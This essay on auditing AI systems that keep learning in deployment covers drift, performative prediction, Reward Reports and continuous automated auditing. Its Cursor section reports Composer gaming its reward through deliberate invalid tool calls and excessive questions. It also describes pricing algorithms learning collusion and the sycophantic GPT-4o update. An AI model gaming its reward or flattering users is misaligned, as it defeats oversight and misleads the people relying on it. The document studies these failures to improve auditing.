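When a system learns in use, its decisions determine which outcomes it observes. Those outcomes change its parameters, which changes its later decisions. An audit finding can therefore become false even if no one edits the code or decides that the system should behave differently.

### The learning cycle

A hiring tool might keep learning while in use. Its policy assigns each applicant a probability, and the tool selects the applicant with that probability. A recruiter reads the selected applications, and the tool receives a reward of 1 for each applicant the recruiter offers an interview and −1 for each one the recruiter doesn't. Nobody reads the rejected applications, so they earn 0.

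The tool therefore learns only about the people it selects. If it starts out rejecting most applicants with gaps in their employment, it will collect few outcomes for them, so the mistake can persist for a long time.

After each decision, the tool updates its parameters. One simple rule, which RL researchers call a policy gradient update, is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θₜ)

Here *t* counts the decisions, and θₜ is the parameters at decision *t*. The situation sₜ is the applicant's details, the action aₜ is to select or reject, and rₜ is the reward. As before, π is the policy, so π(aₜ | sₜ, θₜ) is the probability it gave to the action the tool took. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that action more likely. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action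 more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

Suppose the tool selects applicants from group B with a probability of 38 percent, and a single parameter θ equals the logarithm of their odds of selection, 0.38 / 0.62. The gradient after a selection is then 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.01, one refusal by a recruiter, counted as −1, changes θ by 0.01 × (−1) × 0.62 = −0.0062, and the next applicant's chance falls from 38 percent to about 37.85 percent. The policy now differs slightly from the one the auditor tested, and it will change again with the next selection. A real tool would rarely have a parameter for group membership, but parameters for features that are more common in one group can have the same effect.

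### How soon a passing result can fail

Suppose an auditor tests the tool on day 0 and finds that it selects 40 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.95, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The tool keeps selecting 40 percent of group A, but its learning reduces group B's odds of selection by 1 percent a day. After *t* days, group B's odds are 0.613 × 0.99ᵗ, and its selection rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

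| Day | Group B's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 0.950 |
| 26 | 32.1% | 0.802 |
| 27 | 31.8% | 0.796 |
| 91 | 19.7% | 0.493 |
| 365 | 1.5% | 0.038 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule on day 27. A quarterly audit on day 91 finds this 64 days later, and an annual audit on day 365 finds it 338 days later. If 100 people from group B apply every day, the tool selects about 800 fewer of them during those 64 days than it would have at its original rate, and about 9,200 fewer over the 338 days.

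The result depends heavily on the speed of the drift. If the odds shrink by 0.1 percent a day, the tool fails on day 265, and the third quarterly audit finds the problem only eight days later. If they shrink by 5 percent a day, it fails on day 6. An auditor who doesn't know how fast a system is learning therefore has little basis for choosing how often to audit it.

The constant daily rate is a simplification. Under the update rule above, drift would slow as the tool selected fewer people from group B, because only selections earn a reward that changes the parameters. This makes little difference in the first month, but the figure for day 365 is probably too low. With a few dozen applicants a day, random variation would hide the difference between 31.8 and 32.1 percent, so a continuous audit would need a statistical test to decide when to raise an alarm.

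### Change that an auditor cannot find in the code

A learning system has to explore, which means trying actions that currently look worse, because otherwise it would never discover that one of them is better. An auditor can read in the code how often the hiring tool explores, say with one applicant in 20, but not what it will learn from those applicants. Two copies of the tool with the same code and starting parameters can end up with different policies if their early exploration turns out differently.

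Continued learning also makes failures hard to explain afterwards. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that a system's current parameters, stored data and environment together determine how it develops and later behaves. An auditor who wants to reconstruct a failure needs records of all three.

People also adapt to the system. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news service that recommends articles by how many clicks they get. Editors notice which headlines do well and start writing clickbait. The designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed, but the system's recommendations changed it. An audit of the recommendations in January would not cover headlines that editors wrote in June to get recommended.

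Other learning systems adapt too, sometimes much faster than people do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing firms whose prices were set by simple reinforcement learning programs. Each program received its own firm's profit as the reward and could see earlier prices, but the programs could not communicate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response made undercutting unprofitable. Nobody had programmed it, so an auditor who read the code before the simulation began would have found only an instruction to learn what earns a profit.

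The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market much simpler than a real one. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations using the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, and the increase began about a year after they did.

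One would expect this delay if the programs had to learn to keep prices high, and an audit in the first few months would probably have found nothing wrong. But the researchers could not examine the software, so they could not confirm that it learned while in use or that it had learned the same strategy as the simulated programs. The simulation is good evidence that learning programs can arrive at high prices by themselves, and the German study makes it plausible that this also happens in real markets.

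### Performative prediction

The hiring tool, the news service and the pricing programs all change the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this effect in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, which can happen whenever someone acts on it. The theory also covers ordinary predictive models that developers retrain periodically, so the problem is not limited to RL.

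Suppose a lender charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so a prediction of default causes some defaults. For simplicity, let the actual default rate be 5 percent plus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 20 percent, then 15 percent of borrowers default. After the lender retrains it on these results, the model predicts 15 percent. Interest falls, and 12.5 percent default. Further retraining brings the prediction to 12.5 percent, then 11.25 percent, and gradually toward 10 percent.

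At 10 percent, the prediction produces exactly the default rate it predicts, and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. To define this precisely, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a data point *z*. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data the model itself brings about:

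PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

A stable model has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data that result from its own deployment. But an auditor who tests a new model on old records measures its loss on data that an earlier model or procedure produced. The result can be correct for those records and still be wrong once the lender uses the new model.

Retraining converges in the lending example because each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds only half a point of actual risk. If it added more than one point, each retraining would move the model further from the stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions under which retraining converges. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of directly on its parameters.

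A stable model would be easier to audit, because a finding about it could still hold after retraining as long as borrowers kept responding in the same way. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If the lender predicted that 5 percent of borrowers would default, only 7.5 percent would. The prediction would be too low, but its mean squared error would be 0.07, compared with 0.09 at the stable point, because fewer borrowers would default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from the best available ones and develops methods for finding better ones directly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes the best model as a moving target that may also require repeated retraining.

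A stable model isn't necessarily fair, either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that methods for reaching a stable model may increase bias, and describes a variant of retraining that protects underrepresented groups. An auditor who finds that a system has stopped changing still has to test whether it treats people fairly.

### Types of feedback and design risks

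*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, distinguishes three types of feedback. Lambert and colleagues, including Gilbert and Dean, illustrate all three with a thermostat.

Control feedback means that a system reacts to what it observes. For example, a thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold. Its actions vary with the temperature, but the rule is always the same, so an auditor can test it once and expect the result to last.

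Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself. A smart thermostat that learns from past temperatures might start heating more aggressively in winter, so an auditor who tested it in July would have tested a different rule. The hiring tool's parameter updates are also behavioural feedback.

Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, occurs when the world outside the system responds to it. The people in the house might dress differently because the rooms are warmer, and other appliances might use more electricity. These responses can affect the temperature the thermostat measures. Designers find exo-feedback hard to predict, and the reward usually leaves out its harmful effects.

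The white paper then links four design choices to risks. The first choice is how far ahead the system plans. If a self-driving car plans only a moment ahead, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before every stop sign. If it plans too far ahead, it may drive very slowly to save fuel or prepare for congestion several miles away, which could anger other drivers and cause accidents. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk inappropriate flow, because planning further ahead can also bring in information from parts of people's lives that they had kept separate.

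Defining the reward creates the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. For example, a program meant to get through a maze might learn to go around it. The third choice is which information to leave out. A car that observes only the road surface is easier to train, but pedestrians have to make up for what it cannot detect. If such cars dominated the roads, authorities might redesign streets to suit them, which the white paper describes as a form of regulatory capture.

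The fourth choice is whether to train several systems together. The risk raised in the white paper is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people or systems adapt to it. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a market loss of about a trillion dollars. The crash is evidence that automated systems can interact dangerously within minutes, but the algorithms did not need to be learning for that to happen. Most of the other examples are hypothetical, so the paper's list is more useful as a set of questions for auditors than as evidence of how often each problem occurs.

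Gilbert and colleagues conclude that auditors of RL systems must examine these choices before deployment instead of relying only on tests of behaviour afterwards. By their argument, findings about these choices should also stay valid for longer than test results, because learning changes the policy but does not normally change the planning horizon, the reward or the permitted inputs. An auditor who finds in January that the hiring tool's reward ignores rejected applicants can still rely on that finding in June unless the developer has redesigned the tool, whereas a selection rate measured in January may be useless by then.

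### Reward Reports

The white paper recommends that developers record these choices in Reward Reports and update the reports throughout a system's life. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) provide a template and several examples in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that existing documents such as model cards describe a model at one point in time and include too little about how it changes or why.

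A Reward Report has six sections. The first identifies the system, its owner and its dates of use. The second sets out what the system optimises, why the developer chose learning, and how similar systems have failed. It also lists measures the developer monitors but does not include in the reward, such as differences between demographic groups. The third covers the people and institutions the system affects and how they can contest its decisions. The fourth describes the implementation, including how often the developer retrains the system and where the data come from. The fifth reports test results and discusses whether they apply to the deployed system.

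In the last section, the developer sets a schedule for revising the report and lists events that require an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or an affected group using its right to demand an audit. A changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the developer learned.

In one hypothetical example, an RL system advises self-driving cars near a Californian motorway exit to prevent traffic jams. According to the report's changelog, the original planning horizon of 500 metres proved too short, so the developers extended it to 800 metres after consulting the state transport department. An auditor with the report could see that earlier results came from a different design, but readers of New York's bias audits could not see this for hiring tools.

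The most detailed real example concerns BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022 and intended to improve through conversations with the public. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Meta stored their feedback for later training. Gilbert and colleagues, who prepared a report on the system with help from its designers, found that Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model and that its criteria for retraining were unclear. The designers had also not specified any event that would require a new report. The researchers could only suggest that a major scandal might lead to one, such as the scandal over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had tricked into producing offensive messages.

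The report also describes a possible weakness in the feedback. Users gave a thumbs up to only about 4 percent of the largest model's messages and marked about 1 percent as off-topic. If people react only to unusually good or bad messages, training on their reactions could leave ordinary faults uncorrected. Tests by paid workers had a different weakness, because their conversations lasted only 15 messages.

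Meta had not updated BlenderBot 3 by January 2023, so the changelog had no changes to record. The example shows that a Reward Report can reveal missing plans, but it doesn't show that the report can keep up with a system that is learning. A Reward Report is also a developer's document rather than an audit, though an auditor could use it to check whether the developer followed its own schedule and responded to its own triggers.

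For the hiring tool, a sensible trigger might be an impact ratio below 0.85. The ratio would fall below that level on day 18, nine days before the tool failed the four-fifths rule. The trigger would help only if someone calculated the ratio every day.

### Cursor's models

Cursor, a code editor, provides one of the clearest public accounts of a model that learns while in use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company uses people's reactions to train it.

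Jain explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the policy does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

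The policy gradient method needs data from the policy it is currently improving, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new checkpoint and observe their reactions before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share of suggestions that users accepted was 28 percent higher in relative terms.

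By March 2026, the company was using a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor could release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that rate, about 440 versions would appear between two quarterly audits. Unlike the imaginary hiring tool, Composer has releases, and Cursor tests each checkpoint for serious regressions before deploying it. But an outside auditor could hardly do a full audit several times a day.

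Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. If an auditor had measured how often Composer completed its tasks before this shift, the finding would have become unreliable even though Cursor had not intended any change.

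Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to notice, because users trying to get work done will not tolerate it. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw in the code might not be found for months. By then many users would have accepted the edit, which would have counted in its favour. The evidence also comes entirely from the company, so it can show that such failures happen but not how many went unnoticed.

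### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a reward based on users' reactions can change a model in ways the developer's checks miss, although the update was a new release rather than live learning.

OpenAI had added a reward signal from users' ratings, better use of memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its main safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and would not have detected a system that agreed too much with ordinary users.

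OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. They seemed to like it, and the company gave this more weight than its expert testers' doubts. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well. A better check would have used a measure that wasn't part of the reward, like those a Reward Report is supposed to list.

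The length of the test may also have mattered. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy being agreed with today and regret the advice a month later. A system that learned continuously from the same ratings could drift in the same direction without a release at which anyone could stop it. Undoing the change would also be harder unless the developer had kept earlier checkpoints.

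### If most models are frozen

One objection is that few deployed models work like Composer. Jain calls Cursor's approach unusual and says that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgements, and release a new model only every few months. If the hiring tool were frozen between releases, it would select the same applicants with the same probabilities on day 90 as on day 0, and the audit could remain accurate for the whole quarter.

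Freezing the model between releases removes behavioural feedback, the main cause of drift in the worked example. Exo-feedback continues, because people can still adapt to a frozen model. For instance, applicants might learn which phrases the hiring tool favours. If group A learned them sooner, the impact ratio would fall even though the model had not changed. Gilbert and colleagues similarly argue that chatbots' effects on society can keep changing while their parameters stay fixed. But such changes depend on people's behaviour and will often be slower than those in a system that updates itself every few hours.

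How much freezing helps also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the hiring tool collected feedback every day but updated its parameters only once a week, by the same total amount. It would then fail the four-fifths rule on day 28 instead of day 27. If it updated once a quarter, the impact ratio would stay at 0.95 for 90 days, provided the applicants stayed the same, and fall to 0.49 on day 91. An auditor who tested the new version before its release could prevent the harm, but a report from an audit on day 90, though correct when issued, would be out of date the next day.

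## The case for continuous automated auditing

If software had calculated the hiring tool's impact ratio every day, an auditor could have learned of the failure soon after it happened instead of at the next quarterly or annual audit. This is the main argument for continuous auditing. The auditor doesn't have to predict how fast a system will change, because the software keeps measuring it. Daily measurement would also reveal changes that start outside the system, such as a different mix of applicants. However, the auditor has to decide in advance what to measure and which results should raise an alarm.

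### From accounting to AI

Accountants developed continuous auditing once companies kept their records on computers. Groomer and Murthy introduced the idea in 1989, with audit modules built into a company's database applications. In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper added a layer of monitoring software for auditors. Such software can check every payment for an approved order and report any without one, while an auditor who visits once a year usually checks a sample.

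In 2022, researchers connected this work to auditing AI. They defined continuous auditing of AI as "a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. This is harder than checking whether a payment has an approved order, because someone has to turn a norm such as fairness into a number before software can check it.

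The same researchers assessed 35 published tools and frameworks for auditing AI. They gave each one a point for each of six criteria it met: collecting data, working automatically, using criteria set in advance, covering legal requirements, being able to operate in real time, and repeating its checks regularly. Seven scored five or six, which the researchers rated as highly suitable for continuous auditing. Ten scored three or four, and 18 scored two or less. Regular repetition was the criterion met least often.

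The scoring was generous. Ordinary audits also collect data, use criteria set in advance and cover legal requirements, so a tool could reach the middle category without being continuous. The top category included both Fairlearn, software that measures how a model treats different groups, and capAI, a procedure for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. A company could run Fairlearn every night, but capAI consists largely of documents that people have to complete. The survey is good evidence that little software for continuous AI auditing existed in 2022, but it doesn't show how well that software worked, because the researchers judged the tools from their descriptions without testing them.

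### What the software has to record

An automated audit needs records that the system's operator may not have kept. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence to answer specific questions about an AI system. They studied what auditors would need in two projects.

In one project, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits, such as the operator's name and the applicable law, and its staff could correct the results. The auditors wanted to know how confident the model was about each type of detail over time, and whether a particular run had finished successfully. In the other project, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform for researchers to analyse. The auditors wanted to know whether the platform had checked users' consent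 and which software libraries each study had used.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues derived four requirements from these projects. The operator has to work out which records matter at each stage of the system's life. The auditing software has to accept records in many formats, collect them automatically, and let people without technical training analyse them. The researchers knew of no existing set of tools that met all four requirements. They partly implemented their own design in a prototype called AuditBox.

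The choice of records also affects what an auditor can conclude. A model's confidence scores can stay high while it makes more mistakes, for example when permits start to use a new layout. The agency's records of staff corrections would show this better, provided staff kept correcting the results carefully.

Cai (2024), an internal auditor at a digital bank in China, describes in *Continuous Auditing and Risk Monitoring* how auditors can follow changes to borrowers' credit limits. Some checks apply a rule to every change, such as requiring evidence that the borrower can afford a higher limit. Others compare groups of borrowers. Each month, the auditors check whether the bank is raising limits for borrowers with the credit scores it intended, and after six months they check whether those borrowers miss payments less often than others with similar scores.

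Auditors can also look for risks that nobody has written a rule for. Cai suggests using a decision tree, a simple machine learning method that divides borrowers into groups by characteristics such as past missed payments. In Cai's illustration, auditors investigate any group of at least 500 borrowers that misses payments at three or more times the average rate.

The bank example also shows that continuous auditing can be slow. Software can apply a rule on the day the bank raises a limit, but it can't check until July whether borrowers who received an increase in January kept up their payments for six months. If the bank changed its strategy in April, the July result would apply to a strategy the bank no longer used. Measuring more often wouldn't shorten this delay.

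### ETSI's method

In January 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation for information and communications technology, published a technical specification for continuous auditing of AI. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification, describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first that allows companies to track legal requirements for AI continuously and automatically. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release but does not require this method.

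ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) begins with scoping, in which the company collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If requirements conflict, the law takes priority over official standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy.

The company then turns these requirements into measurements, a step ETSI calls operationalisation. It identifies the qualities that matter, such as accuracy or freedom from unwanted bias, and the risks to each. For every risk it does not accept, it sets a requirement, at least one metric, a method of measurement and a schedule. It must justify any pass mark for a metric by the system's intended use. The company records all of this in a document that software can read and use as its settings. Stakeholders must approve the document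 before the automated checks begin.

After that, the software repeats a cycle, which can start on a scheduled date, after an update to the system or after a warning sign such as drift. The software gathers evidence from logs, model parameters and outputs, compares the measurements with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. If it doesn't, the company has to correct the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

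ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers will appear in the summaries or logs. Software scans them every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. The system passes if the scanner detects personal data in no more than 0.5 percent of outputs and log entries. ETSI explains that a limit of zero would often be impractical because scanners sometimes mistake harmless text for personal data. The result for July 2025 is 0.3 percent, so the system passes. At that rate, 100,000 outputs and log entries would produce 300 detections.

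A second example concerns a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. The software compares recent data with the training data every day, using the Population Stability Index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the training data in category *i*, and pᵢ is that category's share of the recent data. Suppose half the sales in the training data came from phones and half from computers, but phones now account for three quarters. The index is 0.25 · ln 1.5 − 0.25 · ln 0.5, or about 0.27. ETSI's example has the same value, with a threshold of 0.20. After three days above the threshold, the software reports that the system temporarily fails to conform, and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data.

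The company can use the results in three ways. In self-assessment, it reviews them and records the system's status itself, which is closer to continuous monitoring than to auditing. In a third-party assessment, it gives the results and evidence to an independent body, possibly through a live data connection, and that body decides whether the system conforms. For certification, an accredited body uses the evidence to issue and maintain a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that software could renew or revoke automatically.

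On every route, the audited company defines the scope, chooses the metrics and runs the software that produces the evidence. An outside auditor with a live connection would see results quickly, but only the results the company's software sent. ETSI makes the company responsible for the integrity of this evidence, so a careful auditor would also want to check some of it against the original logs.

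ETSI (2026) claims in its announcement that the method lets companies and auditors detect failures in real time, but the speed of detection depends on the scan schedule. In the support assistant example, a leak that began just after a weekly scan could go undetected for almost a week unless a new version triggered an earlier scan. Both of ETSI's examples are invented, so they explain the method but don't show how often it finds real problems.

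### APRA's criticism of dated checks

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has also called for more continuous checks. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large firms used AI. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) reported that firms relied on "point in time and sample based assurance methods", which it considered poorly suited to models that learn, adapt and degrade over time. Few firms had continuous checks that could promptly detect drift, bias or a failed control.

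The letter does not say how many firms there were or describe any case in which a dated check missed a failure. It is therefore evidence of an experienced regulator's view, but it does not measure how much firms lose by checking too rarely. Its description also fits frozen models less well, because they do not learn in use.

APRA now expects firms to monitor their AI systems continuously and in proportion to the importance of each use. It also expects firms' risk and internal audit staff to be able to assess these systems independently, but many of them lack the skills and tools. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts with AI suppliers covered audit rights or changes to the model. Without such terms, a bank could measure a model's outputs every day and still not know that the supplier had replaced the model.

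### False alarms

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Even if a system treats two groups equally, their approval rates will differ slightly by chance. Auditors use statistical tests to decide when a difference is large enough to investigate. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when there is no real difference. If software runs such a test every month, each time on new data, a fair system has a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93 percent.

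One remedy is to make each test stricter. If each of the twelve monthly tests had a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the year would stay below 5 percent. But the auditor would have to know the number of tests in advance, and stricter tests are more likely to miss real differences.

Testing by betting lets an auditor check a system after every decision. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg et al., 2023) applies the method to AI. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and in effect bets that the system favours one group over the other. If the bets keep winning, the score grows, and a high score is evidence of unequal treatment.

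Suppose a lender's model decides on applicants from groups A and B, and the auditor suspects that it favours group A. The software pairs each decision about someone in group A with one about someone in group B. It sets dₜ to 1 if the model approves only the applicant from A, to −1 if it approves only the applicant from B, and to 0 if it treats both the same. With a stake of 0.2, the score K changes after each pair:

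Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ · (1 + 0.2 · dₜ)

If the model approves only the applicant from A in the first pair, the score rises to 1.2. If it approves both applicants in the second, the score stays at 1.2. If it approves only the applicant from B in the third, the score falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The software raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, the bets are fair and the expected score is always 1. The chance that the score will ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler could start with 1, stop at 20 and profit on average from a fair game. The limit holds even if the software checks the score after every pair for years.

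Now suppose the model approves 40 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. It approves only the applicant from A in 0.40 × 0.68 = 27.2 percent of pairs, and only the applicant from B in 0.32 × 0.60 = 19.2 percent. The logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.272 · ln 1.2 + 0.192 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.00675 per pair. The alarm triggers when the logarithm reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes roughly 440 pairs on average.

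About half the time the alarm would come within 320 pairs, but about one time in ten it would take more than 900. The betting method is somewhat less sensitive than an ordinary one-sided test because it allows checking after every pair. The ordinary test, run once on 440 pairs, would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, while the betting method would have about a 65 percent chance of detecting it by that point.

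A lender with 100 applicants a day from each group would reach 440 pairs in less than five days. A small lender might need a year, and its auditor would learn little from checking the score daily.

The wait also depends on the stake. A stake of 0.05 would double the average wait to about 875 pairs. At 0.5, the losses would outweigh the gains and the score would tend to shrink, even though the model does favour group A. Smaller differences need smaller stakes. If the model approved 36 percent of group B, even a stake of 0.2 would be too large, while a stake of 0.08 would raise the alarm after about 1,800 pairs. The auditor can adjust the stake using earlier results, as long as they set it before seeing the next pair.

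This simple version is also slow to detect a change after a long fair period. If the model approved 40 percent of both groups for the first 1,000 pairs, the score would typically fall to about 0.00006. If group B's rate then dropped to 32 percent, the alarm would take nearly 1,900 more pairs to go off. The auditor could restart the score at 1 every month, but each month would then have its own chance, up to 5 percent, of a false alarm. Some related methods for detecting change restart the score automatically, and they limit how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever does.

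Companies that follow ETSI's specification must document the uncertainty of their measurements, but the specification has no rule on false alarms from repeated checks. If software revoked a living certificate whenever a weekly test failed at the 5 percent level, a fair system would probably lose it within a year.

The auditor also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The example tests for any difference that favours group A. Approval rates of 40 percent for group A and 32 percent for group B give an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, which doesn't break the four-fifths rule. To test for a breach of that rule, the auditor could bet on 0.8 times group A's result minus group B's. The score would then tend to rise only if the ratio was below 0.8.

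In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose a similar approach for deployed AI in general. An auditor would set a limit for each property, such as fairness or safety, and continuously estimate the risk that the system has exceeded it. They acknowledge that this is much easier for fairness, where regulations sometimes provide a number, than for safety, which researchers have not defined as precisely.

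### Checking the monitor

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with APRA that a single audit soon goes out of date, but disputes that continuous checks can replace point-in-time audits. The monitoring software can itself be wrong, so someone has to judge whether its metrics represent the requirements, whether its thresholds are defensible and whether it measures what it is supposed to. Brown argues that this has to be an independent professional who examines the evidence on a particular day. Using a second AI system to check the first would raise the same questions about the second.

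Brown also cites APRA's finding that many internal auditors lack the skills to assess AI. He argues that a firm unable to carry out a competent snapshot assessment can't design and run the software that would replace it.

Brown has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he runs BABL AI, a firm that sells independent AI audits, but ETSI's text largely supports his argument. It requires stakeholders to approve the metrics and methods before the automated cycle begins, and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. The text is less strict about independence. ETSI defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in the system, and a company that assesses itself acts as its own auditor. An outside auditor has to verify or accept the method only where applicable, as in a third-party assessment.

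Supporters of continuous auditing can accept that the monitor needs a dated audit and still prefer monitoring to repeated audits of the system. In the hiring example, an auditor could check in January that the software calculates the impact ratio correctly, uses all the applicants and raises an alarm at a sensible level. Those findings could stay true even if the tool's policy changed every day. Brown himself says that the monitor is smaller and more stable than the system, so auditors need to assess it less often. His objection is a good reason to keep human auditors, but it does not weaken the case for automated measurement.

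The work left for the auditor depends on the monitor. A program that divides one selection rate by another takes a few lines of code, and a reviewer can check it completely. A language model that judges whether another model's answers are safe is much harder to assess. The survey of the 35 tools recommended keeping auditing software simple and transparent for this reason. Vadlamani and colleagues ask "who audits the auditor?" when the auditor is an AI model, and see this as a reason to rely on statistical methods.

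An auditor can also test a monitor by planting known faults in the outputs it checks. For the support assistant, they could insert 100 invented phone numbers into test outputs and count how many the scanner finds. If it found only 60, and detected all personal data at that rate, then ignoring false detections, a measured rate of 0.3 percent would imply a true rate of about 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 percent, which is the system's limit.

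The result of such a test can also go out of date. If the company started serving customers in Poland, a scanner tested on English names might miss many Polish ones, and the reported leak rate could fall while the real one rose. ETSI's rule on significant changes should then lead to a new approval, but only if the company recognises that the change is significant. Approving every version would be impractical for a model like Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours. The approval would have to cover a method of testing many versions, and a new approval would be required only when that method might no longer work.

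### Problems without a metric

Even a working monitor checks only what someone has turned into a metric. ETSI's method narrows the scope from the start, because the company can use a source of requirements only if someone can derive metrics from it and audit parts of it continuously. A rule that the support assistant must not leak phone numbers is easy to turn into a metric, but respect for customers is harder to measure, and a company might count swear words instead.

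Even when people agree that a property matters, the choice of metric can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classified Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Fairness-monitoring software confirmed both claims.

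A risk label can be equally predictive for two groups and still be wrongly applied to people in one group more often. Suppose a tool labels 50 of 100 people in group A as high-risk, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60 percent of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of the others, so the label implies the same risk in each group. In group A, 60 people don't reoffend, and the tool labelled 20 of them (33 percent) high-risk. In group B, 72 people don't reoffend, and the tool labelled eight of them (11 percent) high-risk. A daily monitor that compared reoffending rates for each label would find no difference between the groups, while one that compared rates of wrongful high-risk labels would raise an alarm.

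Automated tests can miss problems that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's deployment tests did not measure flattery, so running them every hour would not have caught it in the April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The expert testers who had doubts about the update did not need to define flattery first.

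## The case for auditing again when the system changes

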